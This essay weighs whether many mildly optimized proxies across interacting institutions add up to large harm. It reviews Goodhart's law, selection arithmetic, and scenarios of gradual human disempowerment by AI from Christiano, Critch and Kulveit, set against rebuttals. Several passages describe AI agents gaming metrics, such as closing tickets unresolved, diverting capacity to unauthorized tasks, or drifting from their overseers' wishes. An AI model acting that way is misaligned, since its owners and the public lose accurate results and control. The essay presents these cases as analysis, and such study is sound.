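# Many Mildly Optimized Metrics Across Interacting Institutions: Whether Their Damage Adds Up

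## What it means for many small optimizations to add up

Most large organizations make decisions using numbers that stand in for something harder to measure. A high school reports grades as a measure of what its students have learned. A university uses those grades to look for students who can manage its courses, and an employer uses degrees and university marks to look for graduates who can do the job. Each organization's scores affect the next one's decisions, and this can happen without anyone checking the skill that the grades are meant to measure.

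UC San Diego did examine it. Many first-year students there take a mathematics placement exam, and the university's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) found that the number whose results fell below high-school level grew nearly thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 they made up about one in eight of the entering class. Most of them, one in twelve of all entrants, also fell below middle-school level. All of these students had taken more mathematics than the university requires, and they had high grades. The university created a remedial course in 2016 for fewer than 100 students a year, and by fall 2023 it was placing nearly 500 in it.

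Grade inflation, which made grades less meaningful, is one of four causes the workgroup names. The others are the pandemic, the end of standardized testing in admissions, and a larger intake from under-resourced high schools. The employer at the end of the chain is an illustration, not part of the university's findings.

A teacher rounds up a borderline mark, an admissions reader prefers the slightly better transcript, and a recruiter sorts applications by grade average. None of them has to cheat or even push a metric very hard. Firms, public agencies, universities and lately AI agents make choices of this size all the time. The question is whether thousands of these choices together can do the kind of damage that people usually fear from one very powerful optimizer, and whether it matters that one institution's output is the next one's input.

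### Goals, proxies and how hard anyone pushes

Here, a goal is what an institution exists to achieve, such as sound loans, true findings, or students who know algebra. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that someone uses to steer or reward an institution, a person or a machine. Proxies are rarely avoidable. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell et al., 2023) gives the reasons: most goals are hard to observe directly, nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, and anyone who has to choose consistently between options needs some way to rank them.

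The trouble with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

That sentence is broad, and a narrower term is more useful here. Proxy failure here means the proxy keeps improving while the goal stops improving or gets worse. John and colleagues, who proposed the term, apply it to any divergence between the two, but a proxy can routinely diverge from its goal and still do more good than harm. Within the narrower sense, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a "weak" case, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from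 a "strong" case, in which it is harmful.

Mild optimization means choosing among few options, or making small adjustments, to raise a proxy. A manager who reads ten applications and hires the best-looking candidate is optimizing mildly. Strong optimization means searching very many options, or adjusting without limit. The difference affects both how much harm follows and what people can observe. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under mild optimization, and that stronger optimization can then move the system into a very different domain with little or no warning. A proxy's good record under mild optimization is therefore poor evidence that it will hold up under strong optimization.

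Proxies are linked when one institution's score is an input to another's decision or score. John and colleagues describe how a body that regulates others by a proxy can itself be regulated by a proxy from above, as when general management sets targets for departments, which set targets for their own subdivisions. The high school is in this position because it grades its students and families judge it by where those students get in. Braganza, in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. If so, the admissions office gives people a reason to care about a grade, unrelated to the teacher's reason for awarding it.

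How does a proxy actually come apart from its goal? Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: whoever picks the highest score also picks, in part, the luck or error in that score.
- Extremal: selection moves into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure.
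- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the tie between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them.
- Adversarial: people with goals of their own adapt to the measure, as some residents of Hanoi did in 1902 when French officials paid a bounty for rat tails and they took to breeding rats.

The regressional mechanism is the one nobody can avoid, because it operates wherever a measure is inexact. It is also the easiest to calculate.

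### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

Suppose an office has to choose one project from a list. Each project has a true value G, which the office cannot see, and a score M, which it can. The score is the value plus an error:

M = G + E

Suppose a project's true value G and its measurement error E are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. Value and error then contribute equally to the spread of scores. If a project has score m, the best estimate of its true value is m/2, so we should expect half of its score to be error.

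Now let the office take the project with the highest score.

| Projects on the list | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner | Expected value of the truly best project | Chance that the winner is worse than an average project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 1 in 1,001 |

With ten projects to choose from, the office believes it has gained 2.18 but has really gained 1.09. With a thousand, the overestimate and the real gain both grow to 2.29, so the score is more misleading but the chosen project is better.

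Suppose a thousand separate offices each choose the highest-scoring of their own ten projects, as the first office did. Their scores sum to about 2,180 and their true gains to about 1,090. Around ninety of the offices will have chosen something worse than an average project. Anyone who budgeted from the scores will get about half the gain they expected, which can be expensive. The offices still do far better than if they had chosen at random. This does not meet the definition of proxy failure, because the goal keeps rising along with the proxy.

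This depends partly on the bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers fades as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. Under a power law, huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If errors follow a power law and the goal has a ceiling, tighter selection first raises the goal's expected value and then sharply lowers it. Even selection that seems mild can do harm. For a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.99, they calculate that choosing more narrowly than the top 14 percent can already be counterproductive, and picking the best of ten is about that selective.

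Even so, the expected value in that model falls only to what a random pick would give, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. This holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the error is independent of the goal.

Optimizing a measure can do net harm only if the measure's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the worst options have the most extreme errors, and maximizing the measure lowers the expected goal without limit. They also simulate a more realistic case, a recommendation program whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions will change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, yet the setting with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They present this result only as suggestive,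 and the search it involves is not mild. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds outcomes ranging from the goal reaching its maximum to the goal falling to its minimum.

Across a thousand separate, mildly optimized choices, imperfect scores alone lead to disappointing results but no net loss. One possible cause of a net loss is that raising the proxy reduces something valuable that it leaves out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true value depends on several features of the world and the proxy covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature outside it falls to its lowest possible level.

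In Neth's small example, mildly optimizing a proxy raises true value, but optimizing it too strongly lowers true value below where it started. The example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If both features start at 3, true value is 6 and some resources are unused, so x can rise to about 3.58 without lowering y. That brings true value to about 6.58. Raising x any further requires lowering y. When x reaches 4, y is down to 2 and true value is back at 6. At the proxy's maximum, x is about 4.25 and y is zero, so true value is about 4.25.

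But whether this does harm depends on how much of the unmeasured good there was to lose and how far it could fall, which Neth faults the original argument for overlooking. If we start with 2 of each, a total of 4, the same relentless pursuit of x still ends at 4.25, which is now an improvement. The example also raises the possibility that many mild optimizers drawing on one budget could together push x as far as a single relentless one would.

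Another candidate is the link between institutions. An inflated grade that stays inside a school misleads one teacher and one family, but once an admissions office acts on it, a student can end up in a calculus course without knowing enough algebra. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a similar risk, cascading reliability failures, for AI agents that work across organizations: one agent produces an erroneous output, another accepts it as valid input, and the consequences often broaden at each step. The paper is a catalogue of risks, so it establishes the mechanism as a concern but does not show how often it happens. The remaining candidate is error that many institutions share, which does not average out across them as independent error does.

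### Three meanings of "adding up"

People who say that small optimizations add up may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

In the weakest sense, "adding up" means a plain sum. If a thousand offices each waste a week a year making an indicator look better, the total is a thousand weeks a year. That may be a lot of waste, but no office's behavior makes another's worse. Removing half of the bad indicators would remove about half of the harm.

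Compounding is a stronger claim, that the combined damage exceeds the sum of what each proxy would do alone. The San Diego case illustrates how this could happen. If schools inflate grades but universities still test their applicants, the test will catch many of the students who are not ready. If universities drop the test but grades remain honest, admissions offices can still judge much of an applicant's readiness from grades. With inflated grades and no test, they lose both the signal and the means of checking it. UC San Diego attributes its decline to the combination of its four factors, which is consistent with compounding but also with a plain sum of four separate harms. Telling the two apart requires estimating what each change does by itself, which is difficult because institutions seldom make their changes one at a time.

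The most ambitious claim is that the collective result equals what a single optimizer would choose. This claim concerns where the system ends up, regardless of the size of the loss. In Neth's example, a single planner who cared only about x would finish with x at 4.25 and the other variable at zero. The claim holds if a hundred offices, each raising x a little, finish at that same point. Losses can compound even when the claim is false, because organizations that obstruct one another with conflicting targets can lose far more together than they would separately and still end up at a point that maximizes nobody's proxy.

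The damage that adds up can vary in severity. Waste is the mildest form, where effort goes into the score and does nothing for the goal. Harm to people that the indicators don't capture is worse. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) cites a health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The algorithm used the cost of care as its proxy for medical need, and so gave sicker Black patients too low a priority. This divergence between cost and need stayed largely invisible until outside researchers audited the system. A breakdown that spreads from one institution to others is worse still.

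The extreme case is a lasting loss of human influence, in which people can no longer change what their institutions pursue, even when they can see that the results are bad. *The Chancellor Trap* warns that authority can shift to the metrics by default. It proposes keeping the definition of success open to challenge by separating the people who try to raise a proxy from those who decide whether the system is safe. The hospital case is much less severe, since outsiders could still examine the proxy and object to it. Even a very large total of wasted effort would not be a loss of this kind if someone still had the authority to drop the indicator.

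## The case that the damage adds up

The people who expect the worst from small optimizations usually picture many institutions doing roughly what their incentives reward while the public slowly loses the ability to change course, rather than one institution going badly wrong. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave an influential version in *What failure looks like*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He offered it as more realistic than the stereotype of a single malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

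### Steering by what is easy to measure

Suppose you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many ways of persuading him, see which ones work and do more of those. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because you can't quickly test whether you have helped. Christiano argues that trial and error suits any goal that people can easily measure over a short time, while other goals require them to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well. Institutions already find it easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. He thinks machine learning will widen this gap, because it lets institutions test enormous numbers of strategies for raising whatever they can score.

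He describes what could happen as institutions keep pursuing several proxies. Companies deliver value to customers as measured by profit, but eventually most of the profit comes from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints and increase the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, while voters lose the ability to tell whether they do.

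For a while, people notice failures, improve the proxy and ban the worst abuses. But Christiano expects that as the system grows more complex, these repairs will become too complicated for human reasoning. Institutions would then make repairs by trial and error too, which requires another measurable target. From then on, reformers would face "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals."

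There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a time. Well-informed observers disagree in good faith, since much of what they see looks like ordinary lobbying or corruption. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals, and looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals.

Christiano's post is a forecast without data or a formal model, and it is only partly about mild optimization. Searching a huge number of strategies is strong optimization, even when the target is as ordinary as fewer complaints. If he is right, many strong optimizers with poor proxies could take control away from people, but that would not show that many mild ones could.

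Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the comments that this stage would be stable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what they want, would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-maximizing manipulation. If they had already lost the power to undo such things, he thought, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano conceded that the stage might look quite brief to an onlooker. He added that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

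### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) puts more weight on the pressure companies exert on one another. In his story, software firms sell a tool that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly, and companies that hold back begin to fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they form a small economy by trading with one another in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing. Eventually this "production web" can run without input from anyone outside it.

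Each company in the web roughly maximizes production in its own sector. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes the companies hard to challenge in court, because the test in antitrust law is harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the web is against their interests, they rely on it for their basic needs and cannot stop it. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

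In one version of Critch's story, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose significance. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front.

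In the production web, competition pushes firms that lag in automation to catch up. Critch describes this as a control loop, an arrangement that corrects deviations as a thermostat does with room temperature. A firm that insists on human approval for every contract closes fewer deals and loses business to faster rivals, so it must either drop the approvals or shrink. Either way, the automated share of the economy rises. Making that one firm's software safer, or closing the firm, changes who does the work but doesn't reduce the pressure. Critch therefore wants researchers to work on reducing the pressure and making it easier for competitors to cooperate, as well as on individual AI systems.

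This comes closer than Christiano's account to explaining how small choices could lead to a drastic outcome, because a manager in the production web only has to go slightly further than a competitor already has. However, the story depends on a strong loop. One reviewer who admired the post questioned its assumption that much of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel. If the loop is weaker, a firm that keeps its human approvals might lose a little business but survive.

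### Where does an aligned firm turn on its owners?

Christiano raised a different problem in the comments under Critch's post. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce about as efficiently as possible. He asked at what point that firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition explains why firms produce and reinvest a great deal, but it does not determine what their owners do with the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, a firm that served its owners would presumably work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to secure electricity.

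Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to stop holding them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but the boards never reach an agreement. Critch also suggested that simple goals are easier to bargain over than complex ones. Companies can readily agree to produce more but struggle to agree on how to safeguard human values, so their cooperation promotes production at the expense of those values. If so, linked institutions would tend to converge on crude proxies even if each started with better ones.

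Christiano was not persuaded, because he thought a system that keeps its directors content while drifting further from what they want was a standard example of misaligned AI, and the obvious remedy was to fix the system. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because small shortfalls can compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero.

The arithmetic is right, but it describes a million shortfalls in sequence, each acting on what the previous one left, with no repairs along the way. If a million firms work side by side, each 0.9999 aligned, their average is still 0.9999. Critch's argument therefore depends on institutions behaving more like the sequence than like firms working side by side.

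The two also differed over how much a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano estimated that if everyone else saved 99 percent of their income and you saved 95 percent, your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third, which strengthens his argument.) Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans was tiny, but worried that early on, companies that ignored human values might pull ahead in steps too small to alarm a regulator.

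Shulman agreed with Christiano because he thought a handful of governments could force a slowdown and honest AI advisers would tell their leaders what was coming. Critch still put at least a 10 percent chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until it caused human extinction this century. By 2024 he put a 50 percent chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that led to extinction, though both figures are personal judgments.

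Christiano did not think the scenario far-fetched. Shortly afterwards he published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he described as similar in many ways to Critch's. He and Critch disagreed largely about the remedy, and about whether AI systems that served their owners well would be enough to prevent the outcome.

### Six premises

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. It applies the word "aligned" to these systems too, so an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. The argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI that plots to take power. It has six premises, and the paper supports some of them much better than others.

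| Premise | Support offered | Argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will | Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labor's share is about 60% | Argued, although the figures show that the economy depends on people, which is different from serving them |
| 2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, by voting and buying, and also because the systems need their work and thought | States extended rights to citizens whose taxes and military service they needed | Argued from history |
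| 3. If the systems need people less, people lose influence of both kinds | Oil-rich governments that depend little on taxes are more independent of their citizens | Argued by analogy; assumes that AI can replace most human work |
| 4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Recommendation algorithms have made online content more addictive | Mostly assumed |
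| 5. Misalignment in one system worsens it in the others | Lobbying, advertising and propaganda | Argued that this can happen; assumed that it outweighs the restraint they place on each other |
| 6. If the systems become misaligned together, people lose the power to influence outcomes, probably for good | Scenarios for each system | Mostly assumed |

The most original idea here is that a government's dependence on its citizens protects them. A government that needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army has reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content, even if it is not a democracy. Its police and soldiers can also refuse orders. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has much less reason to worry about discontent or refused orders. The comparison with oil states supports the direction of this effect but gives little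 indication of its size, since even those states need people to run them.

### How trouble spreads between systems

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can influence each other for the worse as easily as they can keep each other in check. States regulate markets and public opinion influences governments, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their money to sway both legislators and public attitudes. The paper's appendix gives examples of influence in every direction: companies buy media outlets and fund political campaigns, states decide which contracts courts will enforce and what schools teach, and culture affects how people vote and which industries can attract staff.

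Using one system to repair another can also move the problem somewhere else. If AI takes over most paid work, the state might respond by taxing AI profits and supporting everyone. People would still have an income, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes, and they would depend on its payments. If the state protects citizens from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever is manipulating them. These trade-offs are real and make up the strongest part of the paper, but they do not show that the problem grows each time it moves. A well-governed state might support its citizens for generations without turning against them.

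The systems may go wrong together even without affecting one another, because people and institutions in all of them have reasons to favor AI. AI companies resist regulation that would reduce their profits, states want an advantage over their rivals, and some people with AI companions would like less stigma. A common incentive resembles an error that many institutions share, which does not average out. If this incentive causes most of the damage, reducing it should help all the systems at once, but if the damage mostly spreads from system to system, the other two can undo a reform in the third. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both processes occur, but we cannot tell from their historical examples how much each contributes.

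A small calculation shows why the strength of the links matters so much. Give the economy, culture and the state one unit of misalignment each, and let each of them also pick up a fraction g of the misalignment in each of the other two. If x is the level at which they all settle, then

x = 1 + 2gx, so x = 1/(1 − 2g)

| Fraction picked up from each of the others (g) | Final misalignment in each system (x) |
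|---|---|
| −0.1 (the systems restrain each other) | 0.83 |
| 0 (no links) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 or more | grows without limit |

Any positive g produces compounding, but at 0.1 the links increase the harm by only a quarter, while at 0.5 they make it grow without limit. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think g can be positive, but they do not estimate it, and they list the location of any tipping points among the open questions.

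### From misalignment to disempowerment

Their last premise covers two outcomes. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or government payments while labor's share of income falls toward zero. GDP grows quickly, but the economy responds less and less to what people want, and almost all economic activity might eventually go toward AI operations. That would be proxy failure across a whole economy.

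Under absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford basic necessities even though the economy looks rich. Past oppressive systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they depended on human labor. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that dependence, which is their main reason for expecting the disempowerment to be permanent.

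The milder outcome becomes the worse one only if people who still have votes, property and public offices fail to use them in time. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this failure to competition. If a country gives up some of the economic benefits of AI to preserve its citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up belonging to states where people have the least influence. This is Critch's control loop operating between countries, and its strength is just as uncertain here. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

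Kulveit and colleagues also disagree with Christiano about the remedy. They argue that a society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows its local instructions. Christiano's question about the shareholders applies here too. If the systems really served their owners, some owners would presumably hear about the danger and try to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might not notice and coordinate in time, because the harm may be hard to recognize in advance and those who resist the pressure to replace people with AI eventually lose their place to those who do not.

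### Weakness that accumulates

In Christiano's slow decline and in relative disempowerment, society can keep functioning, and even prosper, after people lose control of it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a path that ends in collapse. She contrasts the familiar "decisive" hypothesis, in which one superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different parts of society. These disruptions interact and gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until even a modest shock could start an irreversible collapse.

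Her illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and targeted propaganda have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets. Distrust hinders a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

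Only part of this hypothesis concerns proxies. Trading firms and companies that automate jobs are often raising an institution's score, but hackers and makers of biological weapons are not. The hypothesis is therefore broader than the claim that the damage from many mild optimizations adds up, and harms unrelated to poor metrics could be evidence for it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread around the world, but most economies recovered, so it is weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse. She does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and calls for dynamic models that researchers can check against historical data and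 experiments. Such checks could test whether societies are taking longer to recover from shocks of about the same size, as they should if resilience is wearing away.

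## The case that competition and resistance keep it small

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who writes about AI risk, has observed that since the industrial revolution societies seem to have used more and more proxies, or imperfect indicators, and optimized them more heavily, while life kept getting better. Independent errors partly average out, which may explain some of this record, but skeptics have stronger reasons to expect the damage from proxies to stay small.

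### What an imperfect agent costs

The economist Robin Hanson answered Christiano in a 2019 blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He thinks Christiano is describing the problem of getting someone else to do what you want, which economists already know well. They call the person who wants the job done the principal and the person paid to do it the agent. An agency rent is what the agent earns beyond the normal price of the work because the principal and rival agents can't see everything the agent knows and does. Agency failure means the principal gets less of what they want, even if the agent earns nothing extra. A mechanic who bills you for an unnecessary repair collects a rent. If he instead replaces a sound part at cost because he fears you will blame him later, he earns nothing extra, but you have still paid for something you didn't need.

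Hanson expects both kinds of loss to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, which would mean that they add up without compounding. Suppose an AI-run department produces 100 units of value a year, and its owners lose 10 and keep 90. If output rises tenfold and the owners still lose a tenth, they keep 900. They would be worse off than before only if they lost more than 91 percent of the larger output. Hanson reads Christiano as predicting a change at least this drastic, and he knows of nothing in the large academic literature on agency that supports it.

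Hanson lists many things that economists have found make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate easily with one another, but the list does not include intelligence. Most economic models of agency assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents and failures in them are still typically modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with an abler adviser, or if all the available advisers became abler, and he suspects the opposite. He thinks anyone who believes AI advisers are different should have to show why.

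Christiano replied that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. In his version of the example, the child suffers when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers, because the child must then defer more and more to their own advisers to keep up. Each ruler may be right to hire the best adviser available, yet all of them may still lose control of their kingdoms. Hanson answered that some models do pair a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that the extra rents in those models are not huge.

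Economists seldom model a principal who reasons less well than the agent, because their usual problems don't call for it, so there are too few such models to settle the matter. Most of their models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Models that make the second assumption can't address the worry that an AI will do something its owner never thought of. Results also depend heavily on the details of the task, so a modest rent in one setting is weak evidence that rents will be modest in another.

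A standard remedy may also not work on AI agents. A company can tie a manager's pay to profits, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay doesn't work on an artificial agent, which leaves human review and built-in limits on what the agent can do. In its example, an agent instructed to resolve support tickets quickly closes them unresolved. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the difficulty of designing an agent to that of writing a complete contract. Nobody can specify everything they want in advance, so we cannot be sure what the agents are optimizing. However, copying an AI agent is far easier than training another human expert, and competition among many such agents should push rents down.

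Christiano does not think his scenario requires unusually large rents. He worries that AI systems could accumulate ordinary ones until they have more say over the future than people do. Suppose all wealth earns 5 percent a year, and each year AI agents collect 1 percent of what people own and keep it invested. After 69 years people are about 14 times richer, but they own only half of all wealth. Hanson could therefore be right about the size of the losses even if Christiano is right about the loss of influence. But the example assumes that the agents can keep what they collect, and Hanson expects most of the wealth that AI generates to go to the AI's owners.

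Hanson is right to ask for a mechanism, because greater ability alone is not a reason to expect losses to grow faster than gains. But his argument gives less reason to think the total damage is limited. Agency failure covers only the principal's losses, and an arrangement that satisfies the principal can still harm someone else. For example, families at a school that inflates its grades may get exactly what they want from its teachers, while the university that admits the students has to teach them algebra they should have learned at school.

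### Firms that steer badly lose money

If a firm's managers pursue a foolish indicator, competition may eventually remove the firm. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that markets keep firms that make a profit, whether through reasoning or luck, and eliminate those that make losses. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had gas stations. Before long, the only travelers still moving would be on that road.

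Milton Friedman (1953) used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits, even though managers may not describe their decisions that way. He wrote that asking managers how they decide is about as good a test as asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how losses could force a firm out, either by exhausting its retained earnings or by leading investors to refuse it more capital.

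If competition works, it limits the damage from bad proxies without a regulator having to identify them. A phone company that rewards its staff for ending calls quickly will lose customers to one whose staff solve their problems. Suppose two groups of firms start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn. If the firms with good proxies earn 8 percent a year on their capital and those with bad ones earn 3 percent, the second group's share of the total falls from a half to about a fifth after thirty years.

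This protects the public only if profit tracks the goal. Suppose instead that the bad indicator is the one that earns 8 percent, because it helps firms mislead their customers. After thirty years those firms would hold about four-fifths of the capital. The process that removes indicators that hurt the firm also spreads those that help the firm and hurt everyone else, which is roughly what Christiano fears. Selection by profit also has little effect on public schools and police forces, which don't go bankrupt when they fail at their purpose.

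Even where profit does track the goal, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. As Alchian put it, the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf." If every phone company rewards short calls, none of them loses customers for it. Alchian also gave a reason to expect firms to share mistakes. Managers who are unsure what works copy whatever successful firms have in common, such as customary markups and accounting ratios, but some of those firms were merely lucky. He cites a calculation by Émile Borel in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won equally often. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long record of success can likewise be an accident, so an indicator that contributed nothing to it can become standard practice.

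The economic model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) starts from identical firms, so no firm begins with a better-behaved AI agent than its rivals. Each agent divides its firm's capacity A between useful work and an amount b of some unauthorized task. It values the firm's expected profit, but also a proxy score that rises with the logarithm of b. A simpler version shows how the two pull against each other. If each unit of useful work earns a fixed margin p, and the agent gives the score a weight w, it maximizes

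p(A − b) + w ln b, which gives b = w/p

With w and p both equal to 1, the agent diverts one unit of capacity. If competition halves the margin, it diverts two, because useful work now earns less while the score is worth as much as before. In this simplified case, tougher competition increases the diversion. However, the amount diverted does not grow with the firm's capacity, so a larger firm loses a smaller share than Hanson's rule of proportion would imply. An extension of the paper's model lets owners pay for better control of their agents, and if firms differed in how well they did this, the market could select among them.

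Later theory also qualifies the selection argument. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner that a firm maximizing the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. More cautious firms can outlast it. Blume and Easley's own work found that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones, because prices change as capital moves between firms, and this changes which firms are most profitable. Market selection is a real check, but in theory it does not guarantee that the best-run firms win, even when judged by profit.

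Kulveit and colleagues accept that selection limited how harmful a culture could become, because practices that badly weakened a community tended to die out when it lost to competitors. They think AI could loosen this limit, because a harmful ideology would no longer need human followers to keep it going.

### People who fight back

Correction can also come from outside markets. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group use only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and leave out negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that reduces it. He thinks they therefore depict a society that slides toward catastrophe while its members look on.

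People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today, Jedlička points to hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and strikes in creative industries for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than earlier generations did. He expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people displaced by it to form opposing camps. He also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. A permanent global loss of control would seem to require such uniform spread.

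We can add resistance to the earlier calculation, in which g is the fraction of misalignment that each system picks up from each of the others. Let opposition remove a fraction r of each system's own misalignment. The level at which they settle is then

x = 1/(1 − 2g + r)

When g is 0.5, the point at which misalignment previously grew without limit, misalignment now settles at 2 if r is 0.5, at 4 if r is 0.25, and at 10 if r is 0.1. Even fairly weak resistance keeps misalignment bounded, so leaving resistance out is a serious omission.

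Jedlička overstates the omission, though. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protest and revolution as checks on power and argue that AI will weaken these checks. In terms of the formula, r shrinks as misalignment grows. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it loses much of its force when AI can do their jobs. A government with advanced surveillance might predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on officials. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, so pressure in the economy reduces resistance in politics and culture as well.

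This answer is strong for a society that has already automated most of its work and policing, but much weaker for the years before that, when employers still need staff and governments still need taxpayers and soldiers. In those years, the outcome depends on whether people object while they still have leverage, and they may not if the decline is as hard to recognize as Christiano expects. Jedlička replies that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened to them, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. A widely believed warning about disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

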